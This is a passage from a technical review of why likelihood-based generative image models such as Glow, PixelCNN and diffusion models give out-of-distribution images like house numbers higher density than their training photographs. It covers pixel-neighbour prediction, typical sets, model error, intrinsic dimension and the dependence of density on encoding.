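Suppose the prediction errors have standard deviation ρ. In the simplest case, where the layer's output goes straight to the Gaussian, the best scale is 1/ρ, and each value contributes −log ρ plus a constant to the average log-density. Halving ρ therefore adds one bit to the average log-density for each value the layer changes. The density of an image depends on how accurately the network can fill in hidden pixels, and the calculation does not include what the image shows.

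In the usual checkerboard arrangement, each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on images of clothing and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as well, although its training data contained no digits. Its scales were especially large in backgrounds and other single-colour areas, where copying the neighbours is nearly always right. The ability to predict pixels by copying their neighbours transfers to any smooth image.

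Kirichenko and colleagues also found a less obvious mechanism, co-adaptation, in which one layer encodes information that the next layer uses to make its predictions. In one experiment, they replaced the checkerboard with horizontal halves, so that each layer had to predict the top of the image from the bottom or the reverse. The first layer predicted poorly, but the second and third reproduced their half almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing could not work out the top of a digit from its bottom half alone, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the next layer then used.

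If these two mechanisms cause the reversal, blocking them should weaken it, so the researchers tried several changes to the layers. In the "cycle" arrangement, information about one part of the image has to pass through three layers before it can help predict that part. A bottleneck squeezes the prediction network's input through a small number of values, so the network cannot copy every pixel.

| Coupling layers | Trained on clothing, compared with digits | Trained on faces, compared with house numbers |
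| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkerboard | digits higher | house numbers higher |
| Horizontal halves | digits higher, but by less | house numbers higher, but by less |
| Cycle | clothing higher on average | house numbers slightly higher |
| Narrow bottleneck | clothing much higher | house numbers slightly higher |

In the model trained on clothing, narrowing the bottleneck lowered the density of digits but barely changed the density of clothing. This is good evidence that copying from neighbours had been raising the density of digits. The result for faces is more mixed, since none of the changes fully removed the reversal. Either the changes did not completely block the mechanisms, or something else also raises the density of house numbers.

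Changing the input worked better than changing the layers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on 1,792 features that a classifier had computed from each image. Low density then separated the datasets almost perfectly in most comparisons, but the AUROC for house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model was 0.73. The number of features is more than half the number of pixel values in an image, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. However, the classifier had learned its features from labelled ImageNet photographs, so RealNVP no longer had to learn what matters in an image.

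### Detail that all photographs share

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, object that coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN has none and shows the same reversal. They are right, but the broader point about neighbouring pixels still holds. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from earlier ones by design, and the pixels just above and to the left are usually the most informative. Its ability to continue a smooth surface should transfer to house numbers in the same way.

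Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, give a more general explanation that combines the model's bias with the nature of the data. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, which suits them to local features such as edges and textures. Photographs of all subjects share these features, so networks trained on different photographs learn similar distributions for them. A model of animals and vehicles is therefore also a fairly good model of the edges and surfaces in a house number. This explains why the divergence is small enough for the effect of low entropy to outweigh it, which the entropy identity left open.

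Local detail accounts for most of the bits. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) measured this with a two-part code. The first part describes an image's structure by grouping similar patches into clusters and recording which cluster goes where. The second part, the residual, fills in the exact pixel values. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, the residual took about 20 times as many bits as the structure. At that ratio, a 10,600-bit photograph would contain only about 500 bits of structure, while the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits. The comparison is rough, because Glow's code isn't divided this way and clusters of patches are not the same as subject matter. But it shows how a model could model the subject badly and still give an image a high density if the rest of the image is plain.

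### Where simple images land in a flow

Osada and colleagues examined how an image's simplicity affects the flow's output z. A standard Gaussian is densest at the origin, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55.4, from it. They hypothesize that a flow maps simple images to denser parts of this space. They support this with an inequality linking the size of an image's compressed file, how much the flow stretches distances near the image, and the probability in a small ball around z. A smaller file requires more stretching or more probability in the ball.

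The inequality doesn't settle which of the two happens, and its derivation relies partly on experimental observations, so the measurements matter more. Osada and colleagues trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10 and scored two series of images with controlled complexity. One series was random noise averaged over blocks of increasing size, and the other was CIFAR-10 photographs made simpler by averaging or more complex by adding noise. In all ten combinations of flow and series, simpler images landed closer to the origin. In the three flows whose volume term can vary, that term was also higher for simpler images. Both parts of the log-density can therefore be higher for simpler images, which goes further than the formula from Nalisnick and colleagues, where the volume term plays no part.

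House numbers landed at a distance of about 55.4, the same as the CIFAR-10 photographs. Osada and colleagues interpret this as a coincidence in which unfamiliar content pushes house numbers outward and their simplicity pulls them back by about the same amount. Images simplified much further landed closer in. In ordinary Glow, however, the volume term probably contributes more to the reversal than this pull on z does. Moving an image from 55.4 to 50 would raise the Gaussian term by only 286 nats, or 413 bits, so most of a 3,300-bit gap has to come from the volume term.

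### Predictions for contrived images

For contrived images, these accounts yield only predictions, which differ by kind of image.

**Noise-like fooling images** should have a very low density, because their neighbouring pixels are nearly independent and even a model that is good at local prediction can't predict them well. The main exception would be noise with only two possible values. Its entropy is low enough to allow a density similar to a photograph's, which is what PixelCNN++ assigned it.

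Regular patterns should often receive densities as high as those of photographs, or higher. A model that is good at predicting pixels from their neighbours assigns higher density to patterns with broad, smooth shapes than to those with fine stripes or strong contrast.

The density of fooling images made by gradient ascent is harder to predict. The variance formula predicts a high density if the images stay close to the average ImageNet image from which the search starts, while the account based on neighbouring pixels predicts a low density if the changes look like fine noise. Scoring these images would be a useful test because this is one of the few cases where the two explanations give different predictions.

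Adversarially perturbed photographs should lose density when the perturbation looks like noise, and most of the loss should come from smooth areas. Suppose the model normally predicts a patch of sky to within 2 grey levels, and the attack adds or subtracts 8 levels in a pattern that can't be predicted from neighbouring pixels. The error grows to √(2² + 8²), or 8.2 levels, and each value takes about 2 more bits to encode. In foliage, where the error is already 20 levels, the same perturbation adds about 0.1 bits. An attacker could therefore hide most of the change in textured areas. Smooth changes, such as a colour shift or a loss of contrast, should be even harder to detect. Bomatter and colleagues' flow assigns high densities to blurred and low-contrast photographs, which suggests that some smooth changes would raise p(x).

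## High density with little probability, and the case for model error

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers much higher densities than images of animals and vehicles, yet none of the images people have sampled from it look like house numbers. This is possible because the probability of a region is its average density times its volume. A region with very little volume can therefore be extremely dense and still hold almost no probability.

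### The Gaussian shell

In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about 55 from the centre, and fewer than one in ten trillion lie within 50. The centre is still the densest point, with a log-density 1,536 nats above that of the average sample. The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so in practice no sample gets close to the centre's density.

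This happens because the volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions grows with the 3,072nd power of its radius. A ball large enough to reach the samples has about e^12,334 times the volume of a ball of radius 1. The smaller ball's density advantage, at most e^1,536, is too small to offset this difference in volume.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a uniform grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the Gaussian never resemble it.

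### The typical set and the hypothesis about house numbers

Information theory has a name for the region where the samples are. For N independent draws from a distribution p, the *typical set* contains the sequences that satisfy

H(p) − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) ≤ H(p) + ε

where H(p) is the entropy and ε a small tolerance. As N grows, the probability that a random sequence falls in this set approaches 1. For a single image, the condition is that −log p(x) lies within ε of the entropy. In the standard Gaussian this becomes ½ |D − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell. One sample is enough there because its 3,072 independent coordinates act as the sequence.

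Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used a 784-dimensional Gaussian to warn that the densest point can be highly atypical. Nalisnick and colleagues then proposed that the reversal occurs for this reason, because house numbers lie in a region that is dense under the CIFAR-10 model but outside its typical set. They point to a similar case in their clothing model, which gave an all-black image the highest density of any image they tested but never generates one.

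In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues offer the same explanation and add that the reversal doesn't require a deep network. When they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, low density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.02.

Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the trained model. Later papers applied the idea to the true distribution of the data. This is a much stronger claim, because it implies that even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give high densities to images of house numbers.

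Photographs may not behave like the Gaussian. Wang and colleagues note that the known concentration results cover log-concave distributions and certain stationary processes, neither of which describes typical real data. Measured scores are also far more spread out. The Gaussian's standard deviation of 39 nats equals 0.018 bits per dimension, while samples from one diffusion model of CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 0.49 bits per dimension. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both the highest and the lowest densities belonged to CIFAR-10 photographs. The dense region therefore contains normal images, and a test that rejects unusually high densities will reject ordinary photographs with plain backgrounds.

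A Glow model should map its training images to the shell at 55.4, but Choi and colleagues found that theirs mapped CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces to average distances between 42 and 54. Osada and colleagues did find CIFAR-10 photographs at about 55.4, so this varies between models. Choi and colleagues called it premature to treat typicality as the only explanation, partly because an ensemble score called WAIC separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 perfectly even though it can't recognize atypical points in a Gaussian. That evidence is weaker now, since Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate WAIC's performance and Bomatter and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.332 with it.

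### The densest images of a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) searches directly for the dense regions. When a diffusion model has removed only part of the noise, many clean images are still compatible with the noisy one. An ordinary sampler picks among them at random, according to their probability, while the paper looks for the one with the highest density.

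They derived an equation that tracks this image exactly under certain conditions, but for CIFAR-10 each step would cost at least 6,000 times as much as evaluating the network. They therefore used an approximation, which is exact for Gaussian data:

dy = [ f(t) · y − g(t)² · ∇ log pₜ(y) ] dt

Here pₜ is the density at noise level t, and f and g are fixed functions that describe how the noising process rescales the image and adds noise. This is the usual equation for random sampling with the random term left out. The gradient term still pushes the image towards higher density at full strength, but no fresh noise counteracts it. The sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level and then switches to this equation.

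The table gives average bits per dimension for ordinary samples and for the densest setting listed. Values can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 by 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

For CIFAR-10, the gap is about 12,000 bits per image. At several noise levels, Karczewski and colleagues also compared the high-density image with 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image, and none had as high a density.

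The high-density images look unnatural. Switching at a high noise level tends to give blank images, a moderate level gives cartoon-like drawings, and a low level gives blurry pictures. None of the training sets contains cartoons. Blurring real test photographs of faces also raised their density every time, and stronger blur raised it more.

Ordinary sampling misses these images because they have so little volume around them. A noisy face has roughly one smooth completion but an enormous number with detailed hair and skin. Each detailed version is less dense than the smooth one, but together they hold nearly all the probability. In the Gaussian case, the equation leads to the average of all possible clean images, and random samples scatter in a shell around that average.

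Karczewski and colleagues attribute the high densities to the small number of ways a simple image can vary locally. As evidence, they report a 97% correlation between the model's density for a face image and the size of its PNG file, with higher densities for images that have smaller files. The 1,344 images covered seven strengths of blur, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be among unaltered photographs.

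This is strong evidence that a trained model of photographs can assign very high density to regions it almost never samples. But all the densities come from the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether blurred faces are also the densest images under the true distribution.

### Fewer dimensions, less volume

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, extend the idea about local variation to explain the reversal. They start with a three-dimensional model that puts most of its probability on a thin sheet and a small share δ on a thin thread far away. The sheet has width σ in two directions and thickness ε in the third. The thread has length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two. The thread's centre is denser than the sheet's whenever ε is smaller than about σδ.

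For example, let σ be 1, δ be 0.001 and ε be 0.0001. The thread is then ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it, because its volume is 10,000 times smaller. In general, the volume around a point is proportional to

ε³ · (σ/ε)^d

where d is the *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which the distribution extends widely around that point. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. Every dimension fewer divides the volume by σ/ε. If σ/ε were 10, a region of pixel space with 100 fewer dimensions would have 10^100 times less volume.

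This would also explain why the reversal runs in one direction. If house numbers vary in fewer ways than CIFAR-10 photographs, a CIFAR-10 model can assign them high density without giving them much probability. A model trained on house numbers cannot do the same for photographs of animals and vehicles, because high density over a region with more dimensions would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would generate such images.

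To estimate the dimension at an image x, Kamkari and colleagues use only the trained model:

- For a **flow**, they count the singular values of the Jacobian of the map from z to x that exceed a threshold τ. A value near zero marks a direction in which the model's images hardly vary.
- For a **diffusion model**, they add a little noise to x many times and compute the score for each noisy copy. These scores should point straight back towards the surface on which the model's images lie. The number of independent directions among them, counted with a similar threshold, is the number of directions off the surface. Subtracting it from 3,072 gives the dimension.

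They choose τ so that the average estimate for a sample of training images matches a simpler estimate based on each image's nearest neighbours. Their detector rejects an image if its density is low, or if its density is high but its estimated dimension is low. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training data | Other source | Flow, density only | Flow, both | Diffusion, density only | Diffusion, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
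| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The large improvement for house numbers and digits fits the geometric explanation well. Faces remain hard to detect, so a difference in dimension explains that case less well.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, though. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false alarm rate, and the AUROC here uses whichever pair catches the most OOD images. Someone without OOD images could not pick that pair. Using density alone is also a special case of using both thresholds, so the combination can never do worse by this measure. The results also depend on τ. With either of two fixed values, the flow's AUROC for house numbers was about 0.73 instead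 of 0.936. The diffusion estimates of dimension differ greatly from those of established methods on images, although detection only needs the ranking to be right.

### No test works against every source

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set hypothesis and attribute the failures to error in the trained models. They begin with a limit on all detectors that test one image at a time.

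Let P be the distribution of normal images, and let φ(x) be the number that a test computes from an image. The test may use perfect knowledge of P. All the images with the same value of φ form a level set. Now construct a different source Q as follows:

1. Draw an image from P and compute its φ.
2. Replace it with an image from the same level set, favouring some members of the set more than P does.

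Q produces different images from P, but φ has exactly the same distribution under both. Any test based on φ therefore rejects images from Q exactly as often as images from P, so its AUROC is 0.5. The proof only requires that some level sets of φ contain more than one possible image, which is practically always true because φ reduces thousands of pixel values to one number.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional Gaussian and a test based on log p(x). The level sets are circles around the centre. Moving every sample along its circle to the diagonal line gives a distribution Q that looks nothing like a Gaussian cloud, but the values of log p(x) have the same distribution as before. A typicality test fails in the same way because it also depends only on log p(x).

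Sources like this are artificial, so the theorem doesn't imply that a given detector will fail in practice. It shows that a detector can only be good relative to some set of outside sources, which u(x) represented in Bayes' rule. The limit applies only to single images, since a large enough batch from the diagonal line would be easy to recognize.

### If the supports overlap

If images of house numbers have a high true density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, the supports of the two sources must overlap. Zhang and colleagues derive two consequences they consider implausible.

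One objection is that overlap between the two sources limits detection. If both can produce the same images, every test must sometimes be wrong, even with perfect knowledge of P, so no test could tell house numbers from animals without error. This objection is weak because it doesn't establish how large the error must be. In the Gaussian example, a source that produces only points within 50 of the centre lies entirely within the Gaussian's support. A rule that rejects everything within 50 would still catch all of those points, and it would wrongly reject fewer than one in ten trillion points from the Gaussian.

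The other consequence is that a wrong model can be a better detector than a perfect one, as in the earlier example with one-dimensional Gaussians. Suppose the model's density is

p_θ(x) = (1/C) · p(x)/q(x)

where q is the density of the outside source and C makes the total equal 1. This is a bad model of the data, but it ranks images by the density ratio, which is the best possible ranking. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect by treating a pretrained Glow model as the true distribution and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true one. But it detected faces with an AUROC of 0.98, while the true density managed 0.96. The result is odd, but it follows from using p(x) when the ratio is what counts, and doesn't by itself make overlap unlikely.

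They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin has a 75% chance of heads and is flipped 3,072 times, typical sequences have about 75% heads. The all-heads sequence is therefore outside the typical set, although it is the most probable sequence. Replacing a sequence that has exactly 75% heads with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, since all heads is 3^768 times as probable as the sequence it replaced. P alone gives no reason to reject all heads and accept the other sequence.

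This seems correct, and it shows that the typical-set hypothesis leaves out alternative sources. A sequence of all heads is suspicious because we can think of another source that would produce it, such as a two-headed coin, not because it falls outside the typical set. We can't think of a similar source for one arbitrary mixed sequence.

### A small error is enough

Instead of the typical-set hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues propose that house numbers have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, so they would not expect the CIFAR-10 source to produce one even if it ran forever. If so, a model that gives house numbers high density is wrong there. They acknowledge that the assumption of separate supports is untestable.

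A model can be very wrong about house numbers and still be good at generating animals, as a small example from Zhang and colleagues shows. In their example, the true distribution is uniform over a million images, so each has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The model moves 1% of the probability from these images to 10,000 others that never occur in reality, spreading it evenly among them. Each real image now has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, which is lower than the 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ of each impossible image.

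| Number of impossible images | Probability moved | Log-likelihood of a real image, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (perfect model) | 0 | −13.8155 |
| 10,000 | 1% | −13.8255 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.01% | −13.8156 |

A smaller model error is enough to give impossible images high density when there are fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues think real datasets may differ in how many images they could contain, because far more combinations of pixels form a textured pattern than a smooth one.

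The Glow results from 2018 suggest that the error for house numbers could be much smaller than in this example. The CIFAR-10 model needs 7,339 bits for an average house number, and the model trained on SVHN needs 6,319. If there are about 2^6,319 plausible house numbers and the CIFAR-10 model gives each a probability of 2^−7,339, their total probability is 2^−1,020. This estimate is crude because it ignores how much the scores vary, but it explains why nobody finds a house number among the samples. It also means removing the error would have no measurable effect on the model's likelihood for real CIFAR-10 images.

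On the model-error account, the success of typicality tests is not evidence for the typical-set hypothesis. If a model wrongly assigns high density to images of house numbers, their scores will be unusually far from the training average, and a test that measures that distance will flag them whatever their true density is.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the usual networks can represent a better solution. They trained PixelCNN++ to raise the density of clothing while lowering the density of digits. The AUROC for digits went from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So neither PixelCNN++ nor the clothing images force digits to have a high density, although getting this result required training on digits.

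### What separates the two accounts

Both sides agree that the trained model assigns images of house numbers high density but negligible probability. They disagree about whether the true density of these images is high or zero. Kamkari and colleagues find it "extremely plausible" that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so, like Zhang and colleagues, they expect a true density near zero. They object to Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the model fits poorly, but both papers are consistent with a near-perfect model that errs in a region of tiny volume.

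Their main evidence against blaming model error comes from the models' own samples. If those samples are the normal data, the model is exact by definition, so model error can't explain a failure of the low-density test. The test still failed, because generated images almost always had lower densities than images from other datasets. Low density can therefore fail even with a perfect model. But the distribution in this experiment is the trained model's own, which includes any density it mistakenly places on house numbers. The experiment therefore can't show that the true distribution of photographs has the same property.

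The same measurements are better evidence of model error. If the model were exact, generated images and real test images would have the same range of densities. In Kamkari and colleagues' experiments, generated images had lower densities than real ones too, so the real photographs lie outside the model's typical set. This would also explain why Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test worked markedly better when they estimated the entropy from training images instead of the model's samples. The pattern may not hold for every model, since the Glow model that Zhang and colleagues treated as the true distribution gave its own samples higher densities than images of faces.

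Wang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which the true density is available, at least as a lower bound. They used a variational autoencoder as the true source and trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 of its samples. They generated outliers by setting half of the hidden variables to zero, which gives the images a high true density, like points near the centre of a Gaussian. Both models correctly assigned the outliers higher densities than normal samples, but the energy-based model separated the two groups much less than the true density did. A model that assigns outliers lower densities may look like a better detector while estimating density less accurately. The outliers were designed to lie within the source's support, so the experiment doesn't show whether house numbers are in the support of CIFAR-10.

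That question may have no useful answer, because the true density is extremely sensitive to rare events. Suppose one image in a million from the CIFAR-10 source were a house number, perhaps through a labelling mistake. If we use the two Glow models as stand-ins for the true distributions, a house number would take about 6,339 bits to encode (6,319 plus 20 for the one-in-a-million chance), compared with 10,629 for an average CIFAR-10 photograph. The true density would then be 2^4,290 times as high for house numbers as for ordinary photographs. If the source never produced house numbers, their density would be zero. A dataset of 60,000 images is too small to distinguish these cases.

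Both accounts can therefore be right about different images. A high true density is quite plausible for a plane against a clear sky, which CIFAR-10 contains. For house numbers, model error seems more likely if "the CIFAR-10 distribution" means pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, but the typical-set hypothesis becomes plausible if it means whatever the collection process might let through. The earlier experiments with bottlenecks and with training on only complex images also suggest that model error is at least part of the cause.

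Which account is correct affects what could fix the problem. If house numbers have high true density, even a perfect p(x) would accept them. If their true density is zero, a perfect p(x) would reject them all, but training on likelihood barely penalizes a network for failing to learn this, because so little probability is involved. PixelCNN++ learned to reject digits only when the researchers trained it on digits.

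## Density depends on how an image is encoded

The dispute about house numbers treats an image's true density as a fact about the image. It is also a fact about the coordinates that describe the image. Le Lan and Dinh conclude from this that neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can settle by itself whether an image is an outlier, even with a perfect model. Their argument has three premises:

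1. With unlimited data and model capacity, whether an input is an outlier should not depend on any continuous, invertible change of encoding.
2. Such a change alters densities and can alter their order.
3. Density thresholds and typicality tests use nothing but the density.

Le Lan and Dinh support their first premise, the *invariance principle*, by comparison with classification. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after it is converted to another colour system, and a perfect classifier stays perfect if it undoes the conversion first. They think whether an image is an outlier should likewise depend on the thing photographed, not on the numbers that record it.

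The second premise is the change-of-variables formula that flows rely on. If z = f(x), then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

If f only shifts and rescales, such as by dividing every pixel value by 255, the determinant is the same everywhere, so ranking images by density gives the same order as before. A non-linear map can change that order.

### A one-pixel example

Suppose each image is a single grey pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1, and the true density is p(x) = 2x, so bright pixels are more common. Image A has brightness 0.2 and density 0.4, and image B has brightness 0.8 and density 1.6. If we store x³ instead of x, each density is divided by the derivative of x³, which is 3x². The density at A becomes 0.4 / 0.12 = 3.33 and the density at B becomes 1.6 / 1.92 = 0.83.

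| Stored value | Density at A | Density at B | Denser image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0.40 | 1.60 | B |
| x² | 1.00 | 1.00 | neither |
| x³ | 3.33 | 0.83 | A |

The images and their frequencies are the same in every row. The chance of a brightness between 0.1 and 0.3 is always 8%, but cubing the brightness shrinks that interval from a width of 0.2 to 0.026, which raises the density there.

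Fixing the false-alarm rate does not remove the dependence on encoding. A rule that rejects the least dense 5% of images rejects those with brightness x below 0.22 if the file stores x, and those with brightness above 0.97 if it stores x³. If the file stores x², all images have the same density, so there is no least dense 5% to reject.

A typicality test has the same problem. Under the x² encoding, every image's log-density equals the average, so every image is perfectly typical. Le Lan and Dinh also give the example of a Gaussian, which is densest at its centre in ordinary coordinates. They describe it by a radius r and a set of angles, which in 3,072 dimensions multiplies the density by r^3,071 and a factor that depends on the angles. In any fixed direction, the density is then zero at the centre and highest at a radius of 55.4, where the samples are.

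### Any ranking at all

The uniform density in the x² example comes from a general method. In that example, x² is the probability that a random pixel is no brighter than x, and replacing a value with this probability always produces a uniform distribution. For an image with many values, we do this for the first value, then for the second using its conditional probability given the first, and so on. This map, called the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, works for any distribution with a positive density on a convex region, and it gives every image a density of 1.

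Le Lan and Dinh also prove that one can choose the ranking freely. Let s(x) be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Leave every value of the image unchanged except the last, x_D, and replace that one by

∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, from 0 to x_D

The determinant of this map is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by it gives the new density, s(x). With p(x) = 2x and s(x) = 2/(3x), the integral gives x³, the encoding in the table. For CIFAR-10 images, changing how just one of the 3,072 values is stored can put the densities in any order.

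Requiring the encoded images to follow a particular overall distribution doesn't remove this freedom. In two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region, there is a continuous invertible map that swaps them and leaves the distribution unchanged. One such map makes the distribution uniform, rotates the inside of a ball by half a turn, with the rotation fading out towards the edge, and then undoes the first step. So even if a flow turns photographs into a perfect Gaussian, that doesn't determine which photographs end up near the centre.

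### How much the principle asks

According to a review by appliedAI, a German AI organisation, the ICLR conference rejected the paper mainly because the reviewers did not accept the invariance principle. The organisation also considers the principle too strong and still sees a need for density models.

The swapping result gives a reason to agree. Suppose a detector uses only the distribution and the point being tested. Swapping two points leaves the distribution unchanged, so the principle requires the detector to give both the same result. Since any two points can be swapped, it must give every point the same result. The principle therefore rules out every method that relies on the distribution alone, not just density thresholds. Classification avoids this problem because it also uses labels, which stay with their images when the encoding changes.

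One can respond by giving up the principle or by giving the detector more information. Le Lan and Dinh choose the second and call for explicit assumptions about what anomalies look like. A much weaker principle would support the same advice, namely that whether an image counts as an outlier should not depend on choices people made for unrelated reasons, such as the colour system of its file.

The argument assumes that the density is positive everywhere. It does not apply to images with zero density, because a density of zero stays zero in every encoding. If house numbers have zero density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assume when they blame model error, a perfect model would reject them however the images are encoded. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that assumption because even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere.

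### Are pixels the natural encoding?

There are several ordinary ways to encode a pixel, and they give the same image very different densities. Density therefore depends on the encoding even if we exclude encodings designed to mislead a detector, which nobody uses to store photographs. Pixel values are arguably the natural choice, since a small change in them usually looks small, but that still leaves several encodings to choose from.

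Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, calculated how density changes when images are encoded in hue, saturation and value (HSV), another standard colour system, instead of red, green and blue. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, the switch added between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. That spread of 1.58 is larger than the gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow. The result shows that the switch can change how photographs rank by density, but because all 20 images come from CIFAR-10, it doesn't show that SVHN's house numbers would fall below photographs in HSV.

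Let V be the largest of a pixel's three colour values and C the difference between the largest and the smallest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching to HSV multiplies the pixel's density by 6VC, so dark and greyish pixels lose the most. If two photographs have the same V in every pixel but the second has a tenth of the first's C, the second's log-density falls by an extra log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per pixel, or 1.11 bits per dimension. That is enough to reverse a gap the size of the one between the two datasets.

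Training can't determine which encoding is right. Dauncey and colleagues point out that changing the encoding adds a term to the log-density that doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the training gradients stay the same. A model can therefore learn to generate convincing pictures even though its densities depend on an arbitrary choice of encoding.

Particle physicists have the same problem with much simpler data. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) used a flow to find the least dense 1% of simulated collisions, each described by the masses of two jets of particles. They then repeated the search using the logarithms of the masses, a common way to prepare such data. The two selections shared only about 20% of their collisions. Kasieczka and colleagues conclude that no set of coordinates is best in advance. *Model-Agnostic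 Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) calls this dependence on coordinates an inherent limitation of methods that look for low density.

### Digital images are discrete

A stronger reply is that stored images have probabilities as well as densities. Converting them all to another lossless format preserves each image's probability, so their ranking by probability cannot change. No critic seems to have published this reply to Le Lan and Dinh, but they acknowledge that their construction does not directly apply to discrete inputs and that invertible maps leave probabilities unchanged.

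The choice of coordinates for a continuous density cannot fully explain why models score some out-of-distribution images above their training images. PixelCNN assigns exact probabilities to stored images, and it still scores images of house numbers above the photographs it was trained on. Converting the images losslessly to another format would not reverse that ranking.

Even when pixel values are whole numbers, whether an image has low probability depends on which images count as different. In an example from Le Lan and Dinh, nearly all pixels are one of 1,000 almost identical shades of black, each with a probability of about 0.001. White also has a probability of about 0.001, and one dark grey has a probability of 0.0001. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a threshold between 0.0001 and 0.001 rejects only the dark grey, which is hard to tell from black.

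Storing the same pixels with 16 levels per colour instead of 256 merges all the blacks and the dark grey into one colour with a probability of about 0.999, and white becomes the rarest colour by far. The outlier has changed from grey to white, even though the scene is the same.

Unequal steps cause a similar problem. Ordinary image files store a value closer to the square root of the light's intensity than to the intensity itself. Suppose someone squares the stored values to recover the intensity, rescales them to the range from 0 to 255 and rounds. Levels 0 to 11 all become 0, and no level becomes 254. Dark images that differed only within those lowest levels become identical, and their probabilities add up. *iVPF* (2021), a paper on lossless compression, notes that an invertible map that changes volumes can stop being one-to-one after rounding. Reducing the resolution also merges images,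 and CIFAR-10 and SVHN both consist of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

Statisticians had already defended ranking by density on the grounds that measurements are discrete. Evans and Jang (2010), in *Invariant P-values for model checking*, treat a continuous model as an approximation to measurements of finite accuracy. If the instrument divides its range into cells of equal volume, ranking the cells by density also ranks them by probability. Anyone who later transforms the data should correct the density for the change in volume, which restores the original ranking.

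This makes the ranking consistent, but it gives the original measurement a special status. For example, the least surprising squared length of a point from a three-dimensional standard Gaussian is 2 under Evans and Jang's method if the instrument recorded the three coordinates in equal steps, and 1 if it recorded the squared length itself in equal steps. For photographs, the verdict would depend on how the camera and the file format divide up light. Le Lan and Dinh note that manufacturers tuned film and sensors to look good on particular reference pictures, which has little to do with detecting outliers.

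### Why a ratio does not change

Comparing two densities removes the problem. If u is the density of another source, changing the encoding divides both densities by the same determinant:

p_Z(z) / u_Z(z) = ( p_X(x) / |det| ) / ( u_X(x) / |det| ) = p_X(x) / u_X(x)

In the one-pixel example, let u be uniform in x, so its density is 1 at both images. If the file stores x³ instead, the density of u becomes 8.33 at A and 0.52 at B, but p/u is still 0.4 at A and 1.6 at B. The rejection rule with an alternative source uses densities only through this ratio, so it satisfies the invariance principle.

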